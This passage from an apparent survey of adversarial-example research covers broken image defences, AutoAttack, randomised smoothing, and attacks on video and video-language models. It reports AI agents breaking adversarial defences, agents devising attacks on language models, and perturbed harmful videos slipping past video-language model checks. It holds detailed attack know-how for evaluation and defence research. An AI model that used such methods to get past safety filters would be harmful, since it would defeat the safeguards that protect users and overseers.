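| Input transformations, such as JPEG and quilting | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
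| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The datasets and perturbation budgets differ between rows, so the order is not a ranking. Defense-GAN, for instance, defended only MNIST. Athalye and colleagues count Defense-GAN as partly broken and the six defences above it as completely broken. They could not reduce the robustness originally reported for the last two defences.

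The paper also lists signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without the weights does better than one with them.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

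Some claims of robustness are easy to check. If the limit on changes to each pixel value, ε, is more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, which leaves nothing to classify. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a defence tested it with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without new techniques. A common mistake in the defence papers' own tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it for the new one.

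They began each case by reading the paper and code to find reasons the original test might have failed. They then wrote a loss function for the attack, chose a way to optimise it, and used each failed attempt to revise both.

One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the gradient describes only the current one. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. Adding k-winners-take-all had therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

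Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and rejecting those where the gap between the top logit and the others shrank too much. For example, the gap for a typical clean image might shrink from 8 to 7, while the gaps for adversarial images shrink by more. Projected gradient descent makes the network overconfident, so the gap might start at 40 and shrink to 25. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops close to the decision boundary, where a gap of 0.1 might become −5.

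Tramèr and colleagues therefore copied the logits of a clean image xₜ from another class:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

z(x) is the list of all the logits for x. The detector's makers had claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images in its simpler setting. When the attack also averaged the objective over random noise, the detector caught none, though it still flagged some clean images by mistake. Earlier tests had also averaged over noise, but they used the usual loss, which still produced images that the classifier labelled with too much confidence.

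A third defence combined three networks and four scores, and relied heavily on random sampling. It misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier made a mistake.

The successful attacks were all simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence with one loss where possible, and checking that a higher loss means a more successful attack. If a complicated defence depends on one component, the attacker should concentrate on that component. If the gradients are poor, a query attack may work better even when the attacker has the model's weights.

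Recent defences still perform much worse against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, than against non-adaptive ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web pages as images. With JPEG compression at quality 60, an agent's accuracy was 40.0% under a non-adaptive attack and 8.3% under an adaptive one. With random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than its margins of error.

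### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test that anyone can run without adjusting it. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which looks for any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, which tries nine wrong labels in turn.
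- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels.
- The Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent with momentum and an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. It checks its progress at set points, for example after 22, 41 and 57 steps of a 100-step run. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

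The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, deals with networks whose logits are very large:

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If the logits grow to 200, 100 and 0, the loss is still −0.5, but the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, which is how defensive distillation had blocked earlier attacks.

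AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss needs at least three classes, and the version aimed at a chosen label needs at least four. Neither works on a deepfake detector that only distinguishes real from fake, so anyone testing such a detector has to change AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for the other the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those.

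Combining different attacks makes the test more reliable. On a k-winners-take-all network with adversarial training, FAB failed on every image and left accuracy at 79.3%. The two versions of Auto-PGD left 40.0% and 32.3%, the Square Attack left 20.4%, and all four together, as AutoAttack, left 18.5%. The network's makers had reported 52.4%. But Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left only 0.16% on a similar network, so AutoAttack can show that a defence is weaker than reported and still overstate its robustness. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

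*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It also lists each model's best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), so a later attack can correct the AutoAttack result. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

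### The best results and the limits of scale

The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard all use training methods derived from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests reached 59.5%, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 74% in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network as first on RobustBench.

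ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually allow the attacker only half that budget, 4/255. At that budget, the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested for ℓ∞ robustness had 27.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 63.4% on clean images. That result is from 2020 and is weak evidence about newer networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set. To see whether more scale would solve the problem, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

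L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, which depends on how realistic the synthetic images are. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. A prediction that far beyond the data is very uncertain, but it suggests that better methods will matter more than larger training runs.

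The team also showed attacked images to people in a small test, and estimated that people would label only about 90% of them correctly, because the attack had changed what some images appeared to show. One horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. 100% is therefore the wrong target for these tiny images at this attack budget, and some of the network's answers still counted as errors may be reasonable.

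The drawbacks that Mądry and colleagues found remain. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean inputs, scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack left out of training.

### Randomised smoothing

A defence with a proof avoids the problem of weak tests. In randomised smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets the top label A with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the result:

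R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and R is 0.32.

Moving the image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where the share of copies with the top label falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, the share starts at 90% and at worst falls to 68% for a perturbation of length 0.2 and to 50% for one of length 0.32. The proof uses nothing about the network except p_A, so it covers every attack of a given length.

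A radius of 0.32 is small for a large image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, each value can change by 0.0008, about a fifth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Stronger noise means a larger σ, but it also hides the image, which lowers p_A and makes the classifier less accurate.

The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, which limits the radius further. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 0.95. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, and the label may already be wrong.

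In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. On MNIST, one network trained with a provable method had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between those two figures, which are less than one percentage point apart.

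### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Five years later, AutoAdvExBench tested whether language models could automate them. To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences and found 211 suitable ones with public code. They got 46 of these to run, in 51 versions, and added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

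A perfect score may be impossible by that standard. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with just over half of its clean accuracy, so a similar defence could count as unbroken even after a very good attack.

The agent has four tasks in order: get the defended classifier to run, make it differentiable, attack it with a single gradient-sign step, and extend that attack to projected gradient descent. In the first results, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. The agent never worked out how to fix gradients that existed but pointed in a useless direction.

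By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had raised the best results to 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones by combining several agents. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones, so success on the first set was a poor guide to success on the second. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. The attacks were already cheap in the March tests, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

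Agents can also adjust and combine existing attacks. In *ARMOR* (2026), Lee, Korgialas and colleagues used language models to tune three image attacks, including the saliency map attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack, and to blend their perturbations. They report better transfer between architectures and list deepfake detection among the method's uses. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box attacks on language models. These attacks outperformed more than thirty existing methods, but the agents did much worse without access to the earlier methods' code.

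## 2018 to 2021: attacks on video classifiers

An attacker who has a video classifier's weights can compute an input gradient for a whole clip and run the standard image attacks without modifying them. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) ran the basic iterative method against a range of video classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The attack succeeded on 93.0% of the videos that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

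For this attacker, the 2,408,448 values in a 16-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels mostly mean more computation. An attacker who can only send queries would need about 4.8 million of them to estimate one gradient by finite differences.

An attacker targeting video must also account for things that don't arise with a single image. The classifier combines frames, so a change to one frame can affect the output for later ones. The attacker may not know which frames the classifier will group into a clip. A perturbation that is invisible in every still frame may show as flicker when the video plays, so limiting the change to each pixel may not be enough to hide it.

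### Changing only a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, tested whether an attacker has to change every frame. Their main targets process each frame with a convolutional network and pass the results to a recurrent one. To concentrate the perturbation in a few frames, they measured it with the ℓ2,1 norm, which adds up the ℓ2 norms of the individual frames:

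minimise λ·Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂ − L(x + δ, y)

δₜ is the perturbation to frame t, and λ sets how much its size counts. Suppose the attacker perturbs four frames with an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 each. The ordinary ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation is 0.1, and the ℓ2,1 norm is 0.2. A perturbation of 0.1 in a single frame has the same ordinary norm, but its ℓ2,1 norm is only 0.1. If both raise the loss equally, the search prefers the single frame.

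The team used UCF-101, a set of 13,320 videos of 101 human actions. In each example video, the perturbations shrank from frame to frame and were almost zero by the end, but the network kept giving wrong labels there because the early frames had already corrupted its running summary of the video. The team then changed only the first few frames of each 40-frame video. Changing 8 frames fooled the network on every video, changing 4 fooled it on 91.8%, and changing 1 on 59.7%. These attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and the average perturbation was about 28 times as large with one frame as with all 40.

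Memory made video classifiers easier to attack. By perturbing the first 20 frames, Wei and colleagues fooled LSTM and GRU networks on every video. Both are recurrent designs that retain information for longer. A network that averages the features of all the frames misclassified 87.3% of videos. Perturbations computed on the averaging network fooled the LSTM on 96.8% of videos, a higher rate than on the averaging network itself. The effect can fade, as in one example with 8 perturbed frames where the correct label returned for the last 4 frames.

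Video classifiers without a recurrent layer can also be vulnerable to a change in one frame. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success on 99.5% to 100% of videos against I3D, a 3D convolutional network, with one changed frame per video. The attack searches for the most influential frame and can move pixels as well as change their values. The paper measures image quality by structural similarity instead of a norm, so its result is hard to compare with the 59.7%.

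### Attacking through optical flow

In a two-stream classifier, the motion stream takes optical flow as input, but an attacker can change only the frames. Common flow algorithms such as TV-L1 and Farneback are hard to backpropagate through, so the gradient stops at the flow fields. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, avoided this problem by estimating flow with FlowNet2, a neural network that allows backpropagation to the pixels.

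Every frame except the first and last contributes to two flow fields, one with the frame before it and one with the frame after. Its gradient is therefore a sum of two terms, where Fₜ is the flow from frame t to frame t + 1:

∂L/∂xₜ = (∂L/∂Fₜ₋₁)(∂Fₜ₋₁/∂xₜ) + (∂L/∂Fₜ)(∂Fₜ/∂xₜ)

The attacks targeted a ResNet-152 that classified short UCF-101 clips using ten optical flow fields computed from 11 frames. Its accuracy without an attack was 74.0%. A single gradient sign step on all 11 frames with ε = 0.005 reduced this to 25.7%. A second attack perturbed one frame at a time, starting with the frame that had the largest average gradient, and recomputed the gradients after each failure. It reduced accuracy to 3.8% and changed an average of 2.9 frames when it succeeded. At ε = 0.015, accuracy was 0.8%, slightly below the 1% expected from guessing.

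The perturbations transferred poorly when they were small. The team tried the single-step attack on separately trained classifiers that used the older flow algorithms:

| Flow algorithm | Accuracy, clean | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 (attacked directly) | 74.0% | 25.7% | 12.9% |
| TV-L1 | 69.6% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| Farneback | 68.9% | 68.3% | 28.0% |

A stronger attack on the older optical flow algorithms may be possible. Inkawhich and colleagues computed their gradients entirely with FlowNet2. They could instead have run the real algorithm forwards and approximated only its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with JPEG. In the flow experiments, Inkawhich's team also attacked only the half of the classifier that processes motion. The team argues that fooling this half compromises the whole classifier, but did not test a classifier with both halves.

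### When the attacker does not know where a clip starts

A classifier for live video, such as security camera footage, usually moves a window along the stream and labels each clip in turn. An attacker who intercepts the stream and adds a perturbation can't know where each window will start. If the windows overlap, the same frame may be fifth in one clip and ninth in another.

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured how much a clip's starting point changes the perturbation computed for C3D, a 3D convolutional network that takes 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels. They used the basic iterative method to perturb clips with different starting points, then compared the perturbations for the same frame. When the frame's position in the clip differed by one place, the average correlation between the two perturbations was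 0.32 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. A perturbation computed for one starting point therefore fits the next one poorly.

The attack also has to run in real time, so the team trained a network in advance to generate a universal perturbation p, 16 frames long, which the attacker adds to the stream over and over. They wanted it to hide one target action and leave the labels of all others alone, since a stream full of strange labels would raise suspicion. With Q(x) for the probability the classifier gives the correct label, the objective is:

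minimise λ·Σ_target −log(1 − Q(x + Roll(p, o))) + Σ_others −log Q(x + Roll(p, o))

Roll(p, o) shifts the frames of the perturbation p by o places and wraps those past the end around to the start. Training covers every offset o, so p has to work wherever the window begins. This is expectation over transformation, with shifts in time as the transformations.

The team limited the change in pixel values to 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the percentage of target-action clips that C3D misclassified, averaged over all starting points. Jester is a dataset of 27 hand gestures. In the last column, the attacker adds the same pattern to every frame, so the starting point makes no difference.

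| Target action | Trained for one starting point | Trained for all | Same pattern on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.3 | 84 | 87.6 |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.4 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 57.8 | 79.0 | 70.9 |

For the first two actions, C3D still labelled 80% to 88% of clips of other actions correctly. An ordinary universal perturbation made C3D mislabel the lipstick clips about as often, but C3D then labelled only 45.2% of the other clips correctly.

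One repeated pattern was enough for the lipstick clips, probably because a single frame already shows what the person is doing. Gestures depend more on movement. Against "shaking hand", the repeated pattern did worse than one that changed over time, and C3D correctly labelled only 54.8% of clips of other gestures. An unknown starting point therefore seriously hinders a perturbation tailored to one clip, but it hardly matters if the classifier relies mostly on appearance.

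### Cutting the number of queries

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, reduced the number of directions that a query attack has to search. Their attack, V-BAD, sees only the top label and its probability. Each step works as follows:

1. Use image classifiers trained on ImageNet to get a trial direction for each frame, with +1 or −1 for every pixel value.
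2. Divide each frame's direction into an 8 × 8 grid of patches.
3. Estimate one weight per patch with natural evolution strategies, using 48 queries to the video classifier. The weight measures how the loss changes when the clip moves along that patch's direction, and a negative weight reverses the patch.
4. Put the weighted patches together and take a sign step.

A 32-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values but only 2,048 patches. With perfect estimates, the result would be the projection of the true gradient onto the patch directions, the closest approximation those directions allow.

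The team attacked one video per class with ε = 0.05 and at most 300,000 queries. The table gives the mean number of queries for successful attacks. The LSTM network takes its frame features from an image classifier.

| Dataset | I3D, any wrong label | I3D, chosen label | LSTM, any wrong label | LSTM, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 3,642 | 60,687 | 784 | 84,294 |
| HMDB-51 | 1,152 | 34,260 | 197 | 44,944 |
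| Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 54,528 | 293 | 70,897 |

V-BAD succeeded on every video when any wrong label would do, and on 93.1% to 100% of videos when the attacker chose the label. The chosen-label attacks needed close to the median of about 50,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed for a single ImageNet photograph with the same access. The number of queries therefore doesn't have to grow in proportion to the size of the input. A version that estimated a slope for every pixel value needed 11,571 queries to get any wrong label from I3D on UCF-101, about three times as many as V-BAD.

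Most of the reduction in queries seems to come from the patches, while the image classifiers mainly made the attack more reliable. In a smaller test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the image classifiers' directions with +1 everywhere, so that each patch simply became brighter or darker. Successful attacks took about 52,000 queries, compared with 50,000 for the full method, but the success rate fell from 100% to 70%.

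Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, instead restricted the search to important frames and the most prominent regions within them. They started from Opt-attack, an image attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. To rank the frames, they removed the perturbation from one frame at a time, and ranked a frame lower if the classifier remained confident in its wrong label.

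The table gives the median number of queries on UCF-101. Every attack succeeded.

| Goal and network | Opt-attack | Selected frames | Selected frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, C3D | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| Any wrong label, LSTM | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
| Chosen label, C3D | 207,945 | 313,229 | 167,217 |
| Chosen label, LSTM | 445,279 | 566,719 | 399,655 |

Selecting frames alone raised the query count in three of the four cases, because finding the right frames also takes queries. In chosen-label attacks, this search used almost 40% of all queries. *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (2021) also criticizes the number of queries spent on the search, and proposes learning to select frames during the attack. Restricting the regions saved more queries, but the changes inside them were larger. These attacks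 had no fixed pixel budget, so their query counts are not comparable with V-BAD's.

### The flickering attack

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and changed the offset from frame to frame. This leaves only three numbers to optimise per frame. For the 90-frame version of I3D they tested, that is 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million if every pixel had its own offset. The attack has no counterpart on a single image, where it would only be a uniform tint.

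The search minimises a classification loss plus λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂), where the two penalties limit how visible the flicker is:

D₁ = (1/3T) Σ δₜ²

D₂ = (1/3T) Σ (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (1/3T) Σ (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

The sums run over all frames and the three colours, and the first frame counts as following the last. D₁ penalises the size of the offsets, which Pony and colleagues call thickness. D₂ penalises roughness. Its first part grows with the difference between the offsets of successive frames, and its second part grows when that difference changes suddenly.

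Suppose one colour has the offsets +1, −1, +1, −1 over four frames. The average squared offset is 1, and the two parts of the roughness are 4 and 16, for a total of 20. If the offsets are +1, +1, −1, −1, the average squared offset is still 1, but the roughness falls to 2 + 4 = 6.

The classification loss drops to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. From then on, the search only makes the flicker less noticeable.

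The team tested each penalty separately on a clip of a person juggling. Penalising only thickness gave an average offset of 2.97% of the brightness range and an average change between frames of 4.84%. Penalising only roughness gave an average offset of 7.45% and an average change between frames of 2.20%. They judged the second version less noticeable, although a norm of the pixel changes would have ranked it as more noticeable because its offsets were more than twice as large.

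The table shows results for I3D on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions.

| What the perturbation has to work on | Videos misclassified | Average offset, % of range |
|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0 |
| All videos of one action | 90.2% | 13.0 |
| All videos | 93.0% | 15.5 |
| All videos, any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0 |

The flicker for a single video can be subtle, but an average offset of 15.5% is about 40 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Viewers will see a flicker that large, though they may think it comes from the lighting or the camera.

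The team also tested whether attacks transfer between three 18-layer residual networks that handle time differently, using offsets of up to 20% of the range. An attack built on R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 90.3% for an attack built on R3D itself. The table shows the most effective of three types of random flicker, which include shuffled versions of the real attack.

| Network attacked | Random flicker | Attack built on another network | Attack built on the same network |
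|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 57.6% | 70.4% to 74.6% | 90.3% |
| R(2+1)D | 42.0% | 55.8% to 58.5% | 79.0% |
| MC3 | 47.1% | 59.2% to 60.7% | 77.1% |

Much of the effect therefore comes from strong flicker of any kind, and the transferred attacks beat the best random flicker by only about 12 to 17 percentage points. The three networks are also closely related. Video networks in general differ in which frames matter most to their output, and *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for poor transfer.

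For the over-the-air test, Pony and colleagues lit a room with a colour-changing LED bulb controlled over Wi-Fi. A camera filmed someone performing an action and sent the video to the I3D classifier. The bulb can't produce negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half the maximum and raised or lowered it from there. They calibrated its colours to the camera and used smoother perturbations because the bulb takes time to change. They trained the perturbation to work from any starting frame because the bulb and the classifier were not synchronised.

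In one version, they recorded the scene without the attack and computed a perturbation for that recording. They then played the perturbation through the bulb in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" after a delay, because its 90-frame input at first still contained frames from before the attack. A universal perturbation needed no recording of the scene, but its flicker was plainly visible. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate over many scenes.

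### Video transformers and video-language models

Newer architectures are still vulnerable. Plinskiy and colleagues tested several attacks on 19 models, using 100 Kinetics-400 videos. On average, the attacks succeeded on 76.9% of the videos that R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, had labelled correctly. The rate was 66.1% for TimeSformer, a transformer. TAdaFormer had the lowest rate, at 49.5%, but the older convolutional networks TSM and TSN came next, at 54.9% and 58.4%. The researchers conclude that the way a model combines frames matters more than whether it is a transformer. However, the models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

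Shuffling the frames as a defence barely helped, lowering the basic iterative method's success rate from 93.0% to 92.8%. The benchmark adapts attacks to a defence where possible, so this result does not show that a perturbation made for one frame order would still work on another. Adversarial training is another option, but it takes a lot of computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) proposes a single-step version for convolutional networks and transformers, and reports that it speeds up training by nearly 490%.

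Some attacks now directly target the link between frames. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) makes the internal features of large pretrained video models less similar from one frame to the next, aiming to disrupt any classifier later built on them.

Attackers face a version of the unknown-clip problem with video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text. These models usually take only a sample of the frames, and *CAVALRY-V* (2025) warns that perturbing specific frames may fail if the model samples others. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) avoided this by assuming they knew the frame rate. They used the weights of Qwen3-VL to make its internal representation of each part of a video match its representation of the same part of a different video. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answers named the new subject, confirmed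 it was there and denied that the original subject was.

With a budget of 1/255, the attack worked on 35.9% of videos. It needed a budget of 4/255 to reach a similar rate, 38.2%, on still images. The videos and images came from different datasets, which may explain part of the gap. Qwen3-VL also encodes video frames in pairs, so the attacker can use the pixels of two frames to influence each part of the representation. If the model samples the video at a different frame rate, it may pick frames that the attacker didn't change.

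*FeatureFool* (2025) handles unknown sampling by copying one pattern to every frame, as Li and colleagues did for unknown starting points. It reports success rates above 70% against C3D and I3D without any queries, and says that harmful videos altered this way got past video-language models more than 70% of the time.

Attacks made without access to a model's weights vary in effect from model to model. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested classification with perturbations of up to 16/255. Average scores fell by 7.5 percentage points for ShareGPT4Video-8B and 5.2 for GPT-4o, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.6 points higher on the attacked videos than on the clean ones.

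## 2021 to 2026: can a perturbation made on an image model fool a video model?

A perturbation made on an image model can often fool a video model if the attacker accepts any wrong label and can make fairly large changes. Some of the highest transfer rates against video classifiers come from attacks that used no video model.

One team published two transfer attacks on video classifiers in 2021. Temporal translation uses a video classifier as the surrogate, while the Image-to-Video attack, introduced in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021), uses only image classifiers. The team tested both attacks on three video network designs, each with 50 or 101 layers. NL compares distant frames directly, SlowFast has separate pathways for appearance and fast motion, and TPN combines features from several depths to recognize fast and slow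 actions.

The budget was 16/255 in both papers, a size that people often noticed in the tests on still photographs.

### Averaging over shifts in time

Wei and colleagues suspected that perturbations transfer poorly between video networks because each network relies on different frames. They ranked the frames of 400 clips by their importance to each network, for example by blacking out one frame at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

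ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (T(T² − 1))

Here T is the number of frames and d is the difference between a frame's ranks in the two lists. If one network ranks four frames 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, then ρ is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The correlations between the networks were low.

Temporal translation tries to make the perturbation depend less on one network's timing:

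g = Σᵢ wᵢ·Shift₋ᵢ(∇L(θ, Shiftᵢ(x + δ), y)), with i from −7 to 7

Shiftᵢ moves every frame by i places, wrapping around at the ends of the clip. The attacker computes a gradient for each of the 15 shifted clips, shifts the gradients back to match the original frames and averages them, giving less weight to larger shifts. Dong and colleagues had used the same method with small shifts of a still image, but they could approximate the average by blurring a single gradient. Temporal translation computes all 15 gradients, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation.

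The table gives the average percentage of clips misclassified, with NL-101, SlowFast-101 and TPN-101 each serving in turn as the surrogate. The target networks differ in design from the surrogate. Some of the averages come from results that Wei and colleagues (2022) published in a supplement to the Image-to-Video paper.

| Attack | Steps | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 49.0 | 41.0 |
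| With temporal translation | 1 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| With temporal translation and image shifts | 1 | 63.2 | 52.5 |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| With random resizing and padding | 10 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| With momentum | 10 | 40.6 | 33.6 |
| With temporal translation | 10 | 35.2 | 16.3 |
| With momentum and temporal translation | 10 | 63.5 | 44.8 |

Random resizing and padding more than doubled transfer in Xie and colleagues' image tests, but made almost no difference on video. Adding momentum to the iterative attack helped, but the attack still transferred less well than a single sign step, whereas on images it usually transferred better. Wei and colleagues think iterative attacks overfit the surrogate more easily on video because a video has many more input values than an image.

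The benefit of temporal translation also depends on the surrogate. On Kinetics-400, it raised the ten-step attack's success rate from 10.9% to 44.6% with NL-101 as the surrogate, but only from 18.4% to 20.3% with TPN-101. Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN-101 is less sensitive to timing. In a ten-step test with NL-101 as the surrogate, small shifts had a success rate of 43.4%, compared with 23.3% for moving frames to random positions.

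These results fit the idea that different video networks rely on different frames, but they don't prove that this is why attacks fail to transfer. Averaging gradients over altered copies also improves transfer between image classifiers, which process single images and so can't differ in which frames they rely on.

### The Image-to-Video attack

An image classifier has no sense of timing, so a perturbation made on one can't overfit to the way a particular video network uses time. The Image-to-Video attack perturbs each frame xⁱ separately, using the activations g of a middle layer in an image classifier:

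minimise cos(g(xⁱ + δⁱ), g(xⁱ)) subject to ‖δⁱ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, changing the activations from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 4) reduces the cosine from 1 to 9/25, or 0.36. The attack needs no label, which is useful because ImageNet's classes don't include actions such as juggling.

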